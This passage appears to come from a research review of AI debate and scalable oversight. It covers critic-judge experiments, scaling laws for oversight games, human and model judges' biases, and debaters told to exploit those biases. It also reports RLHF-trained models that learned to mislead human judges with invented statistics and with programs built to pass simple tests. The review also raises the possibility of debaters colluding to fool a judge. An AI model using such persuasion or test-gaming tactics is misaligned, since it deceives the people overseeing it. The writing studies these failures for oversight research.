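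Their open debate had a handicap, because one debater had to attack the chosen answer even when it was right. They suggested letting both debaters choose which side to argue.

### Debates about programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues gave the critic that freedom in their May 2026 paper. In their debates, the proposer and critic were copies of one strong model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family.

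The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but could not run the program or see the correct grid.

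Elasky and colleagues compared four conditions:

1. **Answer only.** The judge sees the problem and the solution. This is close to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's ratings train another model.
2. **Open consultancy.** The proposer also defends its solution.
3. **Opening-only debate.** The judge sees the solution and the critic's first assessment, with no further speeches.
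4. **Full debate.** The proposer and critic then argue for two rounds.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have been right 60.8% of the time but scored only 0.38.

In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported the scores for each condition and new results on mathematics. The table shows the paper's macro-F1 scores for programs and puzzles. The critic's own score follows from the error rates in the May paper.

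| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic alone | Judge, consultancy | Judge, full debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
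| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 points |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the differences in the last two are not. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the small Qwen pair.

The larger Qwen pair's gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check. In some debates where both participants correctly called a program right, the judge invented a bug. It once claimed that a line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line just above prevented that. With simpler instructions, the judge's score in consultancy rose to 0.77 while its score in debate barely moved, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. That is the low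 end of the 7 to 16 point range that Elasky and colleagues give for the three successful pairs. They did not repeat the puzzles with simpler instructions, so those gains could shrink too.

Julian Michael raised another concern in the comments on the June post. Judges in consultancy tend to agree with the consultant, and macro-F1 favours a judge who divides verdicts more evenly, even if both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair, the random judges' scores would differ by about 1 point, far less than the 14 points observed. Plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

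### Fewer false acceptances

For those three pairs, full debate reduced the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted. Measured against all solutions, right and wrong, false acceptances fell by between 7.3 and 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. The approximate false positive rates, as shares of the wrong solutions alone, are:

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
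| Gemini, puzzles | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| Opus, puzzles | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| Larger Qwen pair, programs | 64% | 61% | 33% |

Consultancy made the puzzle judges accept many more wrong solutions than they had with no argument. But the proposer's explanation also cut the share of right solutions that Opus 4.5 rejected from about 35% to about 4%. Without it, Opus 4.5 had often rejected right solutions because it had worked out a slightly different rule. Full debate also kept rejections of right solutions low, and it removed much of the increase in wrong solutions accepted.

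For Opus, though, the judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions after debate, slightly more than in the answer-only condition. Its higher macro-F1 therefore came from accepting more of the correct solutions. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, the proposer would be rewarded for many wrong grids.

### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge checks the criticism instead of just repeating it.

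Both held in one debate about a program that builds a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root. For each point, the program counts that point and everything below it, and these counts must add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, when two points attach directly to the root (3 + 1 + 1). The program rejected totals below 3 but tried to build trees for the impossible totals 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem, found no error, and approved the program. When the critic explained the true minimum, the judge wrote its own test with three points and saw the program fail.

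The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected a valid criticism in one debate. The critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong output for zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated zero as a special case. The code had no such case, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common such behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained from debate had done some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of cases in consultancy but only 31% in full debate. For the small Qwen judge, the figures were 67% in consultancy, 53% in full debate and 25% with the critic's opening alone. These two judges seemed to leave the checking to the critic when there was one. No person checked Opus's labels,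 and one of the judges was also a Claude model, so the large drop for gpt-oss is more reliable than the exact percentages.

All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, so this difference does not explain why only some pairs gained. A critic needs to be better at checking than the particular judge, regardless of how well it solves problems itself.

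A further test on the larger Qwen pair supports the condition about the critic's advantage. Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a stronger judge, the 122-billion-parameter model that had also served as debater. This larger judge scored 0.81 in consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the smaller one, but the debate score stayed at 0.84. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. With debate, the smaller judge performed roughly as well as the larger one.

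The condition about checking is harder to confirm, because no pair met one condition and failed the other. The gpt-oss critic scored 0.73 and the judge alone scored 0.79, so the judge might have learned little even if it had checked every objection. Elasky and colleagues call the conditions a hypothesis that fits their five pairs, and caution that the puzzles were also much harder than the programs. Testing the conditions separately would require a pair in which the critic is clearly better than the judge but the judge doesn't check the objections.

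### The first criticism does the work

Rebuttals added almost nothing. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the small Qwen pair, rebuttals changed more verdicts but didn't make the judge better: 104 went from rejection to acceptance and 28 went the other way. This matches what Kenton and colleagues found when comparing one round with three. The result applies only to judging finished solutions, since rebuttals might have other effects in training.

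Going straight from the critic's opening to the verdict saves money. With the Gemini models, those two steps cost $0.13 per puzzle, assuming the proposed solution already exists, compared with about $0.49 for a full debate. More one-sided argument is not a substitute for a critic. When Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant with its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the small one got worse.

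Critics make mistakes too, mostly by approving wrong solutions. They rejected correct solutions in 3% to 11% of all cases on programs, usually because they had traced the code incorrectly, and in less than 2% of cases on puzzles. A judge that cannot run a program can find a false claim about it convincing, but it can check a false claim about a puzzle against several worked examples.

### Mathematics and a minimum judge ability

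In May, Elasky and colleagues had left out mathematics because the available answer keys give only the final answer. In one trial debate, the critic approved a plausible argument for the wrong answer, 300, to a puzzle about sharing out sweets. In another, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted a crucial step without checking it. A judge who rejected that solution because of its reasoning would have been scored as wrong.

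The June post includes mathematics after all, using three sets of competition problems. The team had corrected many of the labels in one set, but that does not solve the problem of right answers with bad reasoning. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
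| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings the total to five of eight combinations of models and subject. But consultancy lowered all three judges' scores below their answer-only scores. Compared with the answer-only condition, full debate raised the larger Qwen pair's score by about 5 points, left gpt-oss's unchanged, and lowered the small Qwen pair's by 5 points. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics is therefore that it lowers scores less than consultancy does. On puzzles and programs, by contrast, debate beat the answer-only condition by 15 to 19 points for each successful pair.

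The June post also explains the results differently. It argues that debate helps when the judge is above a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject. Below that level, judges summarise arguments instead of checking them, and when they do check, they make elementary arithmetic mistakes.

In both accounts, the critic must be better than the judge and the judge must check. They differ on the judge's ability. The May paper found that a judge's general ability did not predict which pairs would gain. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The puzzle results contradict a minimum level of skill at solving the problems, so a minimum makes sense only for the ability to check solutions, which is close to the May paper's condition.

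The conditions also conflict, because a more capable judge is more likely to check but has less to learn from the critic. Debate would then help only judges in a middle range of capability. Kenton and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their weakest judge and the model that judged copies of itself both did worse with debate, and the only gain was in between. Neither study had enough judges to show where such a range begins or ends.

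It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. In debate, they scored within about 3 points of their critics. The June post reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify everything. The May review had found checking in nearly all of this judge's correct verdicts, but a model can write out a check and still defer to the critic. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

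If judges mostly adopt the critic's view, the results depend on the critic being honest. In these experiments, the instructions encouraged honesty by describing a collaborative review in which both participants could win. Michael objected that this is closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial and plan to test competitive versions under training. So far, they have shown that an honest, more capable critic can help a weaker judge. A critic that argued for bad solutions could badly mislead a judge that adopts its view.

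### Measuring the ability gap in Elo points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well supervision works as the gap in ability grows. They treat supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, and give each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other side's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

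1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They assume that the game rating is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps.

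In Engels and colleagues' version of debate, which follows Kenton and colleagues' format, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer. On TruthfulQA, where no text is hidden, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. They found a similar pattern on the story questions and logic puzzles, but almost no change for either role on BoolQ. They consider these results promising because they suggest that more capable debaters don't become better at misleading the judge. We would also expect debaters' ratings to stay flat when both debaters improve together, since the honest debater gets better at exposing the liar.

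Engels and colleagues also estimated success for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every link must succeed. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of links, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden traitor in a group) | 13.5% |
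| Backdoor code (finding a hidden flaw in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames (stopping a simulated AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

Debate leads mostly because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, the estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than a coin toss, and the estimate levels off at about 50% as the gap widens further.

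These figures are a poor guide to how often real supervision would fail. The Elo fit uses only who won, so it can't show whether the judge learned from the debate or already knew the answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a more capable judge would probably do better even without a debate. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure which responses people like, and a 400-point gap on that scale need not mean the same gap in programming or medicine. The estimates also extrapolate linearly beyond the models tested and treat each link in the chain as independent, although an early error could affect every later link.

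Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also instructed their models to deceive but did not train them to, and they assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to mislead the judge, which the study does not cover.

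## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and biases

People who judged debates about a hidden science-fiction story had no opinion about it beforehand. A judge assessing a medical or scientific claim often already has an opinion, which may be wrong. If judges accept whichever argument fits their beliefs, an honest debater can lose despite having the better argument.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people recruited online. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

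Each judge first recorded a verdict and a confidence rating. Then either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued, one for "true" and the other for "false", or a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The models had reference sources to cite, and the judge could question them over three rounds before giving a final verdict. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
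|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The paper's headline figure is a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges. This is the difference between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and about half of it is because consultancy lowered their accuracy. For sceptics, the same difference is 4.7 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

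Judges were overconfident after both procedures, but less so after debate. Their Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probability and outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges in consultancy would have scored better by doing that.

Judges' belief groups were a poor predictor of whose first verdict was wrong. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, partly because someone who rightly believes that masks work can still misjudge a claim about cloth masks. Testing whether debate corrects mistaken judges therefore requires tracking the individuals whose first verdict was wrong.

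### Unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. They first asked each person a general question, for example whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a specific one, for example whether the United States restricted an existing market in the 1970s by banning supersonic passenger flights, or funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the second answer.

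The researchers call judges "grounded" if their general belief is right and "erroneous" if it is wrong. They kept the two groups roughly equal, sometimes by randomly discarding responses from the larger one, so starting accuracy was near or below 50% by design. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and did not know what the judge believed. The human experiments used 507 people in five conditions, and each person read only one debate or took part in one consultancy. These are the three conditions with a single judge:

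| Condition | People | Before | After | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The debate group's 16-point gain brought it to 57.6% accuracy, which is not clearly better than guessing. It had started about ten points below the other two groups. Its judges gave 53 right verdicts out of 92, when guessing would give 46 on average, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The changes in individual verdicts are better evidence of improvement. Nineteen judges went from wrong to right and only four went from right to wrong, which is unlikely to be chance.

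In the third condition, the final question was about a different part of the same topic, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues say the benefit of debate appears to transfer to such questions, because final accuracy was almost the same in both debate conditions. The data don't establish this. The *p*-value of 1.0 reflects a strict correction for multiple tests, but even without the correction, 52 right answers out of 89 is compatible with guessing. The confidence interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, so most of the gain from debate could be lost on these questions.

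Another weakness is that no expert in the subjects checked the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed person might reject that because printed tissue is not the same as a working organ, and the researchers would then classify that person as an erroneous judge.

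### Correcting wrong judges and misleading right ones

We can use the published figures from both studies to separate judges who started with wrong beliefs from those who started with correct ones. For the COVID-19 study, the table includes only mainstream judges.

| Experiment | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
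| Unfamiliar technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from judges who were already right, because far fewer of them changed to a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern at every level of initial confidence. Debate led significantly fewer judges away from the truth, while correction rates did not differ significantly.

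This follows largely from assigning the consultant's side at random. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant arguing for the truth corrected 75% of the judges who had started wrong, well above the rate for debate. But a consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of the judges who had started right. If consultants had been right more than about 70% of the time, and judges had responded to them the same way, consultancy would have produced more accurate verdicts than debate. A model that chooses its own answer may well reach that level, as Kenton and colleagues' consultant did on questions where the judge could see everything.

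Debate also failed to correct many mistaken judges. Among people with an erroneous general belief about the technology, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% but stayed below 50% in every condition that Carro and colleagues tested.

### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. The table shows how eight models did as debate judges when they were not told to hold any particular belief.

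| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, about as much as it fell after debate, so adding an opponent made no clear difference for this judge.

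For the small models, much of the loss in accuracy depended on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, which was better than before the debate, and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant bias toward either position.

Most of the larger models answered correctly from the start, so the researchers tried to create mistaken judges by adding a false general belief to the models' instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, and all five models remained far below chance.

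This is weak evidence that models are stubborn. The judge had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the false answer may just have been following the first instruction, whereas the people in the study were defending beliefs they really held.

Rahman and colleagues assigned beliefs in a similar way, with more favourable results. Their model judges played people with particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19, and were right 78.5% of the time after debate. Model judges without an assigned role were right 69.8% of the time, and human judges 70.1%. They see potential in using role-playing judges to supervise advanced models. But the final scores don't show how much the debate contributed, and the models may have learned many facts about COVID-19 in training.

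### Votes and panels

In theory, a jury can outvote one judge's mistake if the other members don't share it. Carro and colleagues tested this with verdicts they had already collected, grouping 216 people into 72 juries of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

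The paper describes these as the largest gains of any procedure with several judges, but they are the difference between votes before and after a debate, so they show the effect of debate more than of voting. In another condition, 127 people were individually right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate, as often as the majority votes. Weighting votes by confidence added 2.8 points, or two groups out of 72. A panel of three cannot add much in any case. If each member is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time.

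More confident human judges were still more likely to be right. Among those who had read a debate, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole group. A developer could accept only confident verdicts, though a threshold of 85% would leave only about a quarter of verdicts.

The 127 people then discussed the question in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. This group's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

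Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs, had a correct majority in 49.0% of cases after the debate. When they had to discuss the case and reach a consensus, the figure dropped to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the panels that never agreed (about 16 of 386) as wrong. Those panels may account for many of the 24 that went from correct to wrong.

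The models tended to conform to the majority. Without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. With the rule, the rates were 54% and 5%. Minority judges also changed their answers somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones in such panels, but this difference was not significant, and it reversed when the panel contained different models.

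Discussion worked best with mixed panels. Seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy under any procedure.

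### Debaters who exploit biases

The debaters in these studies were not told to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told one debater to do so. Two language models debated which of two suspects had committed the crime in a short detective story, which the judges never saw. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One debater points to a colonel whose jacket has large pockets, and the other to a guest whose pointed heels could have left marks in the carpet.

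The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories, and 64 versions in which one side used one of four tactics:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps referring back to facts from its opening statement and interprets everything else through them.
- **Verbosity:** it adds words and supporting detail beyond what the argument needs.
- **Fallacies:** it relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a misrepresentation of the other side's argument.
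- **Jargon:** it uses legal or forensic language to sound more authoritative.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. They sided with the debater using the tactic about 59% of the time. Averaged over both sides, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.002). Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

| Who used a tactic | People | Chose the first speaker |
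|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. The tactics seem to have helped only the second speaker relative to the ordinary debates, but 72 people are too few to be sure.

The selection of debates probably exaggerated the effect. Before the experiment, six language models judged every version. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the tactic and moved none away, and they rewrote the rest until they met this standard. The result therefore shows that tactics chosen for their effect on models can also work on people, but it doesn't measure how much an average long-winded argument would sway them.

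The judges also did no better than chance on the ordinary debates, finding the culprit 51% of the time. The task was hard because the innocent suspect in each story was the one the original readers had most often blamed. People who can't tell which side is right may be especially easy to sway with a change in style. Judges who can check a quotation or a line of code might be less swayed by style.

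Few people recognised the manipulation. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the side using the tactic, and 11% the type of tactic. Those who correctly named the side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. People answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

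A few judges wrote that they had relied on contradictions in a suspect's story or in someone's testimony. Of the eight who had read a manipulated debate, only two sided with the manipulating debater, compared with 119 of the other 188 judges who had read one. Looking for contradictions could plausibly protect judges from manipulation, but all eight had judged the easiest of the four stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, yet they favoured the manipulating side in 69% of cases. Their higher accuracy came mostly from one story, the missing necklace.

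Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and that side spoke first in the two stories judges found easiest. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

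A judge can also be biased towards the model itself. People who know that a system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* examines this problem, starting with data from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered more accurately than the model alone or people without it.

On the factual questions in that experiment, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. This suggests that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

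This rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone without any real supervision. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model gets 24 of those 30 and 46 of the other 70 right. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 76 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. But the person hasn't caught any of the model's 24 errors on the other 70. If a better model got all 30 of the person's questions right, the rule would score no higher than that model alone.

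In the first of the paper's two new experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people using it were right only 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which is not significantly different from the model alone. These one-turn debates may have reduced the harm people did by overruling the model, but they did not make people using the model more accurate than the model alone.

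In the main experiment, researchers recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Over several weeks, the freelancers read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received lists of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answers. The lists gave them no overall advantage. The researchers had planned the study to detect an improvement of about four questions out of 48, so they could have missed a smaller one.

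After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Time and access to outside sources did not prevent this, perhaps because people had seen the model's answer before they began.

One remedy would be to hide from the judge which answer the model favours. *Confirmation bias* says the ideal judge has no prior opinion and reads a debate without knowing the model's preference. The experiments did not test this, and hiding the preference is impossible when the judge has to evaluate a finished report or program. The paper also recommends comparing any new procedure with simply deferring to the model, and testing whether the procedure still works as questions get harder and models improve. Neither experiment used a debate with several turns, so the results are not evidence against longer debates.

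### Why people gained and models mostly did not

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, while people started near chance. This would also explain why model judges gained so much in the experiments with hidden stories. The starting scores support the idea, but no experiment has varied what a model knows while keeping the debates the same. The idea also doesn't explain why the small models got worse, even though they had plenty of room to improve.

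The researchers tested the effect of argument order on models by showing them each debate in both orders. Order accounts for most of the small models' losses but not for Claude Sonnet 4's.

Other explanations remain untested. Conflicting instructions may have kept models attached to false beliefs, but this cannot explain the mixed results when no beliefs were assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. Carro and colleagues also consider whether debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large, but they did not vary the gap systematically. Human judges presumably had the largest gap and still gained from debate, so general ability may be the wrong thing to measure. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge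 checks the criticism, might explain the results better, but this experiment measured neither.

Debate helped people, but afterward they were still right only 58% of the time, while the larger models were right between 79% and 96% of the time. A developer who needed verdicts on these questions would do better to use one of the larger models, even one that debate had made slightly less accurate. To compare the two kinds of judge fairly, researchers could use facts that became known only after the models' training, so that both would start by guessing.

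## Training a single model against a weak judge

The debaters in the experiments on beliefs and biases were not trained on the judges' verdicts. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, and the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. A judge's errors then matter most when the model can cause them repeatedly.

Suppose two judges each accept 30% of a model's wrong answers. Judge A gets tired and makes mistakes at random. Judge B accepts any answer that cites a precise statistic, and 30% of the wrong answers happen to include one. Both judges would get the same score on a test before training. Training against judge A leaves the rate at 30%, because that judge's mistakes don't depend on what the model writes. Training against judge B teaches the model to put a statistic in every answer, so the judge then accepts all the wrong ones. This can happen whether the judge is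 a person or, as in RLAIF, another model.

### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in ordinary training, without telling any model to deceive. They used two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems.

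People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 freelancers who judged the story answers had three minutes and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

Human verdicts would have been too expensive to use throughout training, so Wen and colleagues used cheaper substitutes to set the reward. For the stories, they used a model that predicted human judgements. They built one version from verdicts on arguments about such stories and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

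| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the increase. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

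The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read than the earlier version's and better at passing simple tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics.

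When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues trained.

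The experiment is now two years old, and its models were far smaller than current ones. A more capable model can more often earn approval by being right, but it may also be better at persuading people when it is wrong. The model in the story task may also have had little chance to improve honestly, because it may not have seen the story. The paper lists the question and the answers as training inputs but not the story, although elsewhere it describes the model as selecting misleading passages from the story. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a modern system.

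### Work that a weak verifier can check

Debate responds to this problem by giving the judge an opponent's objections. Prover-verifier games instead train one model to produce work that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for yes-or-no questions. A strong prover sends a message, and a weaker verifier decides the answer. Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

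In one example, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of the plus sign if there is one, and otherwise the coordinates of whatever looks most like a plus. The verifier then checks that location and answers "yes" or "no". The prover and verifier developed this arrangement during training.

Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Whether we can expect training to produce such a verifier depends on which model, the prover or the verifier, chooses its strategy first.

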